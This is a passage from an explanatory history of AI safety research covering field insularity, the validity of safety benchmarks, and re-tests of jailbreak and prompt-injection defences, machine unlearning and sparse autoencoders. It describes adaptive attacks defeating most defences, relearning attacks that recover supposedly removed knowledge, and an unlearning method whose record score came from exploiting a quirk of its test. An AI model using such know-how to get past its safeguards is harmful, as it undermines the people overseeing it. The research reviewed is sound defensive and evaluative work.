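Celia Ford described the field's social and financial ties in late 2025, in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It and a small circle of like-minded donors also fund many of the programmes that train new researchers. Grantmakers, nonprofit staff and company employees often know each other socially, and some live together or are married. Ford argues that these ties can let a few ideas dominate because nobody outside the group gets to challenge them. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

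Her main example of a fashion is mechanistic interpretability. Hendrycks called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Language processing researchers complained that newcomers ignored mainstream academic venues and reinvented existing methods, the duplication Manheim had warned about. But academics followed the fashion too. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that some of their colleagues had embraced the subject for reasons that included students' need for advisors and funders' need for grant recipients.

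Ford also quotes a group of researchers who compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with research on ape language from 50 years earlier. They feared that a small circle of authors who already expected dangerous AI would read too much into ambiguous behaviour. The group took the danger seriously and wanted stronger evidence for it.

Her article shows that the conditions for groupthink exist, but it does not measure how often funders or forum readers choose worse projects than reviewers would. Close ties also make collaboration faster, and a small specialist field will have many of them whatever its standards. The complaints about the two systems compare roughly as follows:

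| | Universities and conferences | Forums and nonprofits |
|---|---|---|
| What earns credit | Accepted papers and citations | Respected posts, visible output and funders' approval |
| Who judges | Mostly anonymous reviewers | Readers and funders, many of whom know the researcher |
| Speed | Months | Often much faster |
| Likely distortion | Short projects on current models | Fashions, deference to prominent people and repeated work |

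A further problem is that companies can stop their own staff from publishing. A former OpenAI employee told Ford that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. By 2026, the criticism that the field was insular had widened. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that the field had traditionally excluded the public by design.

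Speed is the strongest practical reason to stay outside academia. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Ford that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Delay harms a test of a model that its developer will soon replace more than it harms a mathematical result or a dataset meant to last. The Alignment Journal, which is outside the conference cycle, may suit some of this slower work.

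Byrnes recommended choosing between a university, a company and a nonprofit according to the project and the person. He was happy for donors to fund a particular project under a particular professor, which they could compare on its merits with projects elsewhere. He was much more wary of endowing a professorship in AI safety, because he suspected the university would spend the money on whatever its professors were already doing and add the words "AGI safety" to its press releases.

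## 2022–2026: Safety benchmarks for language models and what they measure

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks wanted to turn parts of AI safety into problems with a measurable score, and many researchers went on to do so. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. Most consist of a list of prompts and a rule for scoring the answers. In one question from BBQ, a 2022 test for social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to choose who is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable". HarmBench, from 2024, contains about 400 harmful requests, and a model scores well by refusing them.

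A small team can build a safety benchmark, run it on a few dozen models and submit the results to the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track. It is harder to show that the benchmark has construct validity, meaning that a model with a higher score is safer.

### Separating safety from general ability

More capable models give better answers to most questions, including questions about ethics or common misconceptions. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher score on an ethics test as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how many safety benchmarks would allow this. Hendrycks had the idea for the study.

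They worked in four steps:

1. They made a table with a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of 12 tests of ability, such as school mathematics and medical questions.
2. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that tests with widely spread scores would not dominate.
3. They calculated the first principal component, which is the set of weights that spreads the models' weighted totals as far apart as possible. A model's weighted total is its capabilities score. This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table, because models that do well on one test of ability usually do well on the others.
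4. They ranked the models by capabilities score and again by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders. It is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Here is the procedure with five models and invented numbers:

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capabilities score | Ethics quiz | Resistance to attack |
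|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 30 | −2.12 | 40 | 70 |
| B | 45 | 60 | −0.35 | 55 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 0.35 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 55 | 50 | 0 | 65 | 80 |
| E | 65 | 90 | 2.12 | 80 | 50 |

The maths scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the knowledge scores a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. Model B is therefore at −0.5 on maths and 0 on knowledge. When there are only two tests and they are positively correlated, the first principal component gives both a weight of 1/√2, so B's capabilities score is (−0.5 + 0)/√2 = −0.35. The rank correlation is

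ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. On the ethics quiz only C and D swap places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. For resistance to attack, Σd² is 24 and ρ is −0.2. A developer could expect a higher quiz score just from training a more capable model, but not better resistance to attack.

About half of the real benchmarks had high correlations with capabilities. These are some of the results for chat models:

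| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Correct judgements about everyday moral situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that an AI judge rates highly | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Correct answers to graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Similar decisions about people of different groups | 0.33 |
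| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attack prompts that people wrote | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Less power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.46 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The tests of ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA are hard to distinguish from them. Resistance to attack is a separate property, as it was for image classifiers, whose accuracy under a strong attack had a correlation of −0.42 with ordinary accuracy.

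The choice of scoring formula can also mix safety with ability. Researchers often want to know whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, which they call calibration. One popular measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is right with probability p and always states confidence c, its Brier score is

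(p − c)² + p(1 − p),

and lower is better. Suppose a weak model is right 60% of the time and says so. Its calibration is perfect, but its Brier score is 0.24. A strong model that is right 95% of the time and claims 85% confidence is less well calibrated, yet it scores 0.0575. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the Brier score, reversed so that higher is better, and chat models' accuracy on a general knowledge test. When they used only the calibration part of the formula, the correlation was 0.20.

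### Objections to the capabilities correlation

A safety property can improve with scale and still matter. If more capable models give dangerous medical advice in 2% of cases instead of 10%, some patients will still come to harm. Ren and colleagues do not deny this, but they argue that if larger models will fix a problem anyway, safety researchers should work on problems that will remain. That is reasonable advice when scale will fix the problem completely and soon enough, but a correlation between ranks does not show either. It shows that better models make fewer mistakes, but not whether the remaining mistakes are tolerable.

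A correlation across models is also weak evidence about a safety method tested on one model. If a new training technique raises a model's TruthfulQA score and leaves its other scores unchanged, greater general ability cannot explain the gain. Ren and colleagues considered a rule that researchers hold the model constant in this way, but thought people would ignore it. In image recognition, early tests of robustness to blur and noise had controlled for general accuracy, but later work stopped doing so.

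Their treatment of GPQA is less convincing. Its creators wanted questions hard enough for experiments on how people can get truthful answers from systems that know more than they do. The main result of such an experiment is the person's accuracy, not the model's. So although the correlation shows that a model's GPQA score doesn't measure safety, GPQA may still be useful for studying oversight.

A low or negative correlation with general capabilities doesn't guarantee that a safety benchmark is good. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this for low correlations. Random scores, for example, would have a correlation near zero. On WMDP, where lower scores count as safer, a model that guesses at every question looks safer than any expert.

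The results also depend on which models the researchers choose. All 26 chat models were open models available by 2024, and eight belonged to a single family, Qwen-1.5. More capable models tend to be newer, so their developers may have given them more safety training, which would raise the correlation even if ability itself did not improve safety. Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. Most conclusions held, but on BBQ's ambiguous questions the correlation was −0.37 for chat models and 0.31 for base models. Even if the 26 chat models were independent, the plausible range for the correlation would be about 0.6 to 0.9 for ETHICS and about −0.6 to 0.1 for the human jailbreaks. The high correlations are therefore fairly secure, but the weak ones could be either positive or negative.

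Correlations between safety benchmarks can be misleading when few models are tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared two benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. In AgentHarm, the model is the agent and receives harmful tasks. Among the first seven models, those that were better at recognising safe records did worse on AgentHarm (ρ = −0.64), which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

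### What the benchmarks leave out

A benchmark may be independent of general ability and still miss the dangers that matter. Yu and colleagues compared the 210 benchmarks with practice in safety engineering, where people assess a risk by its probability and its severity. They counted these features by hand and describe the exact numbers as indicative:

| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
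| Tests only predefined, known risks | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail results | 166 | 79% |
| Uses isolated, single-turn exchanges | 143 | 68% |
| Bases its definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Justifies those levels from research, industry standards or usage policies | 14 | 7% |

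Some of this is unavoidable, because researchers have to know what they are looking for to write a scoring rule, and a fixed test for known dangers is still useful. But researchers can search more widely than most of them do. Of the remaining 40 benchmarks, 33 test for new forms of an expected problem, for example by having a program rewrite attack prompts. Five cover problems well known elsewhere in machine learning, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data, and only two are designed to find behaviour that nobody predicted. A single-turn test also cannot show whether a user can wear down a model's refusals over a long conversation.

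Pass-or-fail scoring can rank models in the wrong order. A model that fails 2 prompts out of 100 by giving working instructions for a weapon would score better than one that fails 5 by writing mild insults.

Yu and colleagues suggest taking account of how often people make each kind of request. They multiply the share of requests that a model does not refuse by the share of such requests in real conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, their refusal rates and query shares give these results:

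| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last column is recalculated because two of the published figures do not match the formula. Yu and colleagues give about 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content, which would be correct if the two categories' query shares were swapped. In both the published and recalculated versions, the largest figure is roughly 800 to 1,000 times the smallest, although the refusal rates differ by only 17 percentage points.

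These figures estimate exposure, but they still count one answer about self-harm the same as one piece of sexual content. Yu and colleagues also account for severity in a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave inadequate responses at the same rate, 12.5%. The estimated burden of potential harm was still about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because Yu and colleagues assumed that far more teenagers used it. A regulator might want that estimate, but it would mislead a researcher comparing the models' behavior.

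### Tests that should agree, and tests that should differ

Many researchers publish a benchmark without evidence that it measures what they intended. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what was being measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, which was common for alignment terms such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If one model passes 90 of 100 prompts and another passes 86, the standard error of the difference is about 4.6 points, so the gap could easily be chance.

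Only 8.1% of these benchmarks were about alignment, so the faults are common across language-model research and not peculiar to safety.

Psychologists cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so they have long checked their tests against one another. Scores on a new anxiety questionnaire should correlate strongly with scores on other anxiety questionnaires (convergent validity) and more weakly with scores on a vocabulary test (discriminant validity). If the same people score highest on the anxiety questionnaire and the vocabulary test, the questionnaire may be measuring reading ability.

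In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues applied both checks to AI. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. They then dropped eight benchmarks, four because nearly all models scored alike and four because of formatting problems. Benchmarks for the same ability usually ranked the models in similar orders, but benchmarks for the same safety concept often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many of the correlations between benchmarks were near zero or negative.

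BBQ's accuracy score failed the discriminant check. Its average correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). One possible reason is that a model that picks John in the question about Maria and John may be biased, or it may have failed to notice that the passage does not contain the answer. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model, so readers could mistake better reasoning for less bias.

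The format of a test also affected the rankings, sometimes more than its subject. Results for race and gender on one bias benchmark were more alike than results for gender on two different benchmarks. Benchmarks that use a language model to grade free-form answers also tended to produce similar results, whatever they were meant to measure.

Some safety benchmarks did well, including over-refusal benchmarks, which measure whether a model wrongly turns down harmless requests. Models that scored high on refusing dangerous requests tended to score low on these tests, as one would expect if some developers just make their models more cautious. OR-Bench, one of these tests, had much more in common with its own group than with any group of ability tests.

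Weak agreement does not prove that a benchmark is bad. Two bias benchmarks may disagree because one is faulty or because they cover different kinds of bias. Desai and colleagues compare safety concepts to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. The score is useful even though the five signs it adds up need not rise and fall together. The findings of Desai and colleagues held separately for models released before and after October 2024, so the sampling objection applies less strongly to them than to those of Ren and colleagues.

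### One score for several behaviours

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter et al., October 2026) examined a single benchmark prompt by prompt, using results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by a Stanford research centre. Four of the leaderboard's datasets might measure the tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of them, models passed between 92% and 94% of the prompts on average, so the scores could no longer separate one model from another. The average on the fourth, HarmBench, was 67%, which still left room to distinguish between models.

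If HarmBench measures one tendency, a single number per model and the difficulty of each prompt should be enough to predict which prompts the model will pass. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. With one number per model, the best prediction gave the true result an average probability of about 72%. With three numbers, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, the average was about 77% (geometric means, calculated from their log-loss of 0.322 and 0.258). Predictions using three numbers were better in all five random splits of the data.

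Copyright was the most distinct. Whether a model reproduces a song's lyrics depends mostly on whether it memorised them, while refusing to help with a bomb depends on how its developer trained it to behave. An invented comparison shows what the total can hide. HarmBench had 100 usable copyright prompts and 298 others:

| Model | Passes on copyright | Passes on other harmful requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
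| F | 10 of 100 | 268 of 298 | 69.8% |
| G | 100 of 100 | 179 of 298 | 70.1% |

G has the slightly better total, although it complies with about 40% of the dangerous requests and F with only 10%.

Even without the copyright prompts, two numbers still predicted the remaining results slightly better than one. Stewart and colleagues also found 13 prompts on which OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal ability behaved differently. When they matched the models on refusal ability separately within each of the three groups of prompts, only one such prompt remained. Much of the apparent difference between the companies may therefore have come from combining different behaviours into one score.

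This audit applies to HELM's scoring, in which two language models grade each answer. Stewart and colleagues counted only a perfect grade as a pass. HarmBench's own scoring method might give a different pattern.

A total score can also reward a model that makes no judgement. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π), where π is the fraction of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that this beat five of the 21 models they tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. AgentHarm has a related weakness. Its main score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses.

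### After a benchmark is released

*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reported on interviews held between November 2025 and January 2026 with five people who had built safety benchmarks. At the time, one worked at a university and four in industry, though two of those four also had substantial academic experience. The developers often did not know whether anyone used their benchmarks. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but could not tell whether any company had adopted it.

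Four of the five had never updated their benchmarks and had no plans to. They said they lacked incentives or the work would take too much time and money. The fifth updated his regularly and estimated an expiry date for each dataset, because he expected companies to train models on any prompt he published. The developers in industry did not rely on published benchmarks in their own safety work. They used internal tests, records of user conversations and deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave.

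Five people, recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media, cannot represent the field. Their accounts are consistent with the weak incentive to maintain a benchmark after publication. But Li and colleagues report no complaints about deadlines or the need to publish, and the developer who had planned to maintain his benchmark gave up because he got no feedback about its use.

### Pressure to publish and the difficulty of the problem

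The effort needed to avoid a fault gives some indication of its cause. Calculating what a constant answer would score on R-Judge takes minutes. Adding error bars takes little longer, and a paper can justify its severity levels by citing an existing standard. Checking a new benchmark against others used to take a lot of computing time, and Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on powerful processors to do it. They have released their results, so a small team can now run a new test on some of the same models and compare the scores.

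Hurried authors might well skip such checks if reviewers do not insist on them. Yu and colleagues found that 94% of safety benchmark papers acknowledged uncertainty, usually in a disclaimer, so their authors evidently knew about the problem. A disclaimer takes only one sentence, which fits the time-pressure explanation, but habit or lack of statistical training could produce the same pattern.

Other improvements take longer than the few months between deadlines. The academic Li and colleagues interviewed had worked with mental health experts, who needed several training sessions and rounds of labelling before they agreed well enough on what counted as harm. Tests with long conversations also cost more to build and score than single questions. In these cases, the conference cycle could plausibly push researchers towards a weaker design that is quicker to produce, because it also counts as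 a new benchmark.

More time would not remove the remaining difficulties. Clinical psychiatrists disagree about harm within their own field, and people in different countries recognise different stereotypes. Nobody can write a complete list of unforeseen dangers. Publishing a test lets others check it, but also lets developers train on it. General ability helps a model recognise a moral problem or avoid a falsehood, so a valid test of either will probably correlate somewhat with capabilities.

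Some faults lie in how a benchmark is used, not in how it was made. BBQ includes questions with a clear answer as a comparison for its ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind reported the score on the clear questions as a safety result. Ren and colleagues suggest that companies present gains in ability as safety for public relations, and that researchers do so to win grants. They offer no data on how common either motive is.

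None of these studies compared conference benchmarks with tests built under other incentives. Companies' internal tests would be an obvious comparison, since one developer described them as constantly adapting to what users do. Companies rarely publish these tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are more valid or only more up to date.

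## 2023–2026: Safety methods that passed their first tests and failed later ones

Researchers use benchmarks to decide whether a new safety method works, so a poor benchmark can make an ineffective method look good. Between 2023 and 2026 this happened in three popular areas of academic research: defending language models against attack, removing knowledge from them, and reading their internal workings with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. In each area, much of the published improvement disappeared when other researchers ran stricter tests.

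### Attacks that are hard to define

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developer tried to prevent. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material the model will read, such as a web page, to make the model act against its user's wishes. Researchers usually score a defence by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. Many developers of defences have reported rates near zero.

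Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that such figures may mean little because researchers had left a simple problem unsolved and moved on to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. The team included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had defeated many of the defences for image classifiers. ICML published the paper in 2026.

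The standard threat model for images defined a successful attack. Nobody has a comparable definition of a harmful answer from a language model, and there is no natural limit on what an attacker may type. Researchers can't count every prompt that leads to harmful text as a successful attack, because that would include a request to repeat harmful text the user has just supplied. Some defences are also meant to withstand an attacker who can retrain the model, which is far more power than the image attacker had.

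The problem is harder to solve for text than for images because text is made of separate words. A program can change a pixel slightly and check whether the attack improves, but there is no equivalent small change to a word. Automatic searches are therefore inefficient, and skilled people still find better attacks than programs do. This also makes defense harder, because adversarial training needs a program that can produce strong attacks throughout training.

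Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Suppose a model under attack gives 100 harmful answers and the judge detects 80 of them. A defence that filters answers with a similar judge may block exactly those 80. The measured attack success rate would then be zero, although 20 harmful answers still get through. Companies also update their models without notice, so two teams that test the same product may be testing different versions of the model.

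The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. Rando's team describe six research areas but do not measure progress over time, and they accept that newer models are generally harder to attack. They argue that a model can improve against typical attacks and still fail against the worst ones. They recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding choose narrow, formal problems on which they can measure progress. The history of image classifiers only partly supports this advice, because formal rules helped people expose false claims but did not lead to a solution.

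### Re-tests of language-model defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a re-test of 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the originally reported rates were near zero for the majority. Developers had typically tested against a fixed list of known attacks, or used weak automatic searches that ignored how the defence worked. By 2020, researchers on image classifiers had already largely adopted adaptive evaluation, which uses attacks tailored to the defence being tested.

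*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a later re-test of nine set-ups for keeping a model from revealing secrets. The test used more than 20,000 attacks from an attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one defence that did not fail was a filter in ordinary software, which checked each answer before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

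Those attacks were not independent, and a different attacker might find a weakness that this one missed. The filter's true failure rate could therefore be higher than 0.02%, the standard 95% upper limit if the attacks had been independent (3/15,000). The task also suits a filter because an operator can usually list the secrets in advance, whereas nobody can list every form of harmful advice. The result fits the argument that a well-defined problem is easier to solve.

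None of this work shows that deadlines caused the weak tests. Rando's team blame poor evaluation and the nature of the problem, and do not discuss deadlines or novelty.

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, does discuss novelty, but mainly as a reason why there are too few defences. An attack paper can count as new if it shows one failure in one product, while a defence has to survive many attacks and keep the model useful. Zhang sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. The balance varied greatly between conferences:

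| Conference | Attack papers for each defence paper |
|---|---|
| CVPR (computer vision) | 4.64 |
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE Security and Privacy | 3.00 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |

Eykholt and colleagues had found a similar excess of attacks over defences at the two security conferences. The three main machine learning conferences publish slightly more defences than attacks, so a general preference for attacks can't explain what they publish. These conferences may be more open to defences, or less strict about testing them.

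The pressure to produce something new is a plausible cause of weak testing, but Zhang's figures do not show this. They count papers cited in reviews of the field, not everything that researchers submitted. The counts also depend heavily on each review's subject. One review of a particular kind of attack cited 34 attack papers for every defence paper, while reviews organised around a kind of defence cited more defences.

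### Forgetting on the test

Machine unlearning is the removal of knowledge from a trained model. A developer might want to remove a person's private data, a copyrighted book or facts useful for making weapons. For a small classifier, the goal is precisely defined as making the model indistinguishable from one trained without the data. Developers of large language models usually can't check this, because they would have to train a second model from scratch. They also often want to remove a whole topic, and the facts about it may be scattered across thousands of documents.

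Researchers often test unlearning by asking the model two sets of questions. The model should fail the questions in the "forget set" and still answer those in the "retain set". Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, looked at 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used this kind of test. Almost half used at least one of the same five benchmarks.

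Thaker's team made small changes to these benchmarks that an ordinary user might make by accident. TOFU, one of the five, contains 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors, and the model has to forget some of them. The team combined a question about a forgotten author and a question about a retained author in one prompt. A model that had never learned about the forgotten author made up an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly. One unlearned model refused to answer either question. Another, which used a method called ECO, answered both correctly, including the one about the author it was supposed to have forgotten.

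They also changed WMDP, the test of knowledge useful for weapons. In its harmless multiple-choice questions, they replaced one wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the material the model was meant to forget. The original model generally did slightly better with this change. But after unlearning with RMU, the benchmark's own baseline method, the same change lowered the model's overall accuracy by about 28 percentage points, to near the level of guessing. RMU had apparently trained the model to fail when certain words appeared.

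A method that removes no knowledge can score almost perfectly on TOFU. Thaker's team wrote a filter that searches each question and answer for the full name of an author the model is supposed to forget and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with a refusal. When the task was to forget a tenth of the authors, the filter blocked 99.7% of the forget questions and none of the retain questions. The one forget question it missed gave only a surname. Such a filter could be useful in a real product, but its score doesn't measure whether the model has forgotten anyone.

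### A record score from a stray word

The clearest case of fitting a method to its test was ECO, whose developers claimed state-of-the-art results on several benchmarks. ECO uses a classifier to decide whether a question belongs to the forget set, and if so scrambles the model's input. For WMDP, the classifier was trained on the test questions instead of the separate training material. It relied on a line that the testing software put before every question to name the topic, which often included the word "college" in the retain set but not in the forget set. Without that line, the classifier was right only 37% of the time, worse than a coin toss.

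Thaker's team tested the first version of the ECO paper and said they did not want to single it out. They blamed the gap between a very hard goal and a much easier test, which may encourage researchers to maximise the score "at all costs". The record score came from a quirk of the benchmark, but the reason this happened is undocumented. It could have been haste, a wish for a high score or an honest mistake.

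The benchmarks' creators had warned about these limits. The WMDP paper said that testing on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety, but Thaker's team found four papers that used no other benchmark. Reviewers could have asked for a second one without any technical insight.

### Knowledge that comes back

Researchers have since mostly tested whether a model can quickly relearn what unlearning was meant to remove. In one test, they split the facts to be removed into two halves, unlearn both, then retrain the model on the first half and question it on the second. If the halves are unrelated, retraining can't have taught the model the second half, so any of those facts that return must have remained in the model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites such tests in which leading methods had recovery rates above 88%.

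*Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) measures accuracy on the forgotten questions after unlearning and again after retraining. Most methods initially reduced accuracy to below 40% (guessing would give about 35%). After one round of retraining on similar but different material, accuracy was usually above 45%, and after five rounds it was around 50%. With the paper's own method, it stayed below 40%. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) also presents a method that resists retraining, and reports that the knowledge was no longer detectable in the model's inner layers.

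These results suggest that knowledge can be removed more thoroughly than early methods managed. But the developers of the new methods tested their own work, as the developers of image defences had, and a stronger test may yet change this conclusion. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared many methods under the same conditions and found that robustness depended on the kind of test. Adding adversarial training to one method did not make it broadly robust.

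*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey from July 2026, repeats the conclusion from the most comprehensive attack tests so far that unlearning is not meaningfully more robust than ordinary safety training, and that both mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it. The survey also lists as a separate failure that unlearning can worsen a model's answers to harmless questions containing words from the forgotten material. Thaker's team had seen this with the term "SARS-CoV-2" two years earlier.

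### What a sparse autoencoder does

The third case concerns a tool for understanding models. When a language model processes a word, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A single number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so people can't read the list directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that turns the list into a much longer one, in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from it. Its developers train it to minimise

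‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀,

where x is the original list, x̂ is the rebuilt one, and ‖z‖₀ is the number of entries in the longer list z that are not zero. The setting λ determines how heavily each of these entries counts against the SAE. One SAE for Google's Gemma 2 model has about 131,000 entries, of which only about ten are active at a time.

Researchers hoped that each entry, called a feature, would stand for one concept a person could name, such as baseball. In 2023 two groups reported that many features seemed to work this way. An overseer might then look for a "deception" feature, or strengthen a feature to steer what the model writes.

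Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so researchers judged SAEs mainly by how well they rebuilt the activations and how few features they needed. They also asked other language models to describe each feature and scored how well the descriptions predicted when the feature was active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that, in many settings, these scores were similar whether the SAEs were trained on a trained model or on one with random weights, which had learned nothing. A high score therefore does not prove that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

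### Simple methods did better

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on two practical tasks: detecting whether a text contained a concept, and steering a model towards the concept while it still answered the question in fluent English. The comparison used 500 concepts for each setting and two sizes of Gemma 2. A detection score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Steering scores run from 0 to 2.

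| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE, feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. It takes very little computing, yet did better than SAEs on both tasks. The last row shows that bad labels explain much of the SAEs' poor detection. When Wu and colleagues picked the feature using examples instead of labels, detection rose almost to the level of the simple methods, but steering did not improve. They acknowledged that the published labels often described particular words rather than broader ideas.

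In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They imagined a practitioner who tries several methods on practice data, then uses the best one on new data. With SAEs among the options, the practitioner chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result was slightly worse than without them. SAEs also gave no consistent benefit when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. The two lead researchers had earlier posted a more hopeful account, and wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that their results were now "substantially more negative".

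In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which had released many of the SAEs others were using, published their own negative results. They had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised in ways absent from the training data. They expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier built from a few meaningful features should ignore accidental patterns. A linear probe, which is just a weighted sum of the activations, was almost perfect (0.999). Classifiers built from SAE features did worse, and extra training on conversations closed only about half the gap.

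The team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them, but did not call them useless. One SAE feature had revealed that only the harmless prompts in the team's data contained questions, so a classifier could have relied on question marks instead of harmfulness. The team fixed the data before the comparison, and this fix also helped the linear probe.

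### Results in favour of SAEs

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebutted *AxBench*. They suspected that the feature labels were the problem and replaced them with the tags that forum users put on their own posts. If a feature was active mostly in posts tagged "baseball", they labelled it "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches and chose a suitable steering strength for each feature. In several forums, steering then worked about as well as LoRA, though not as well as prompting. Randomly chosen features with the old labels did as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported.

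This shows that some SAE features steer a model well, but the test was easier than the original. Wu's team started with a list of concepts and tested how well each method handled them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started with the features that best matched a tag. Someone who needs to control a particular behaviour, such as deception, may find that no feature matches it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to a model, and see more use for SAEs in research than in products.

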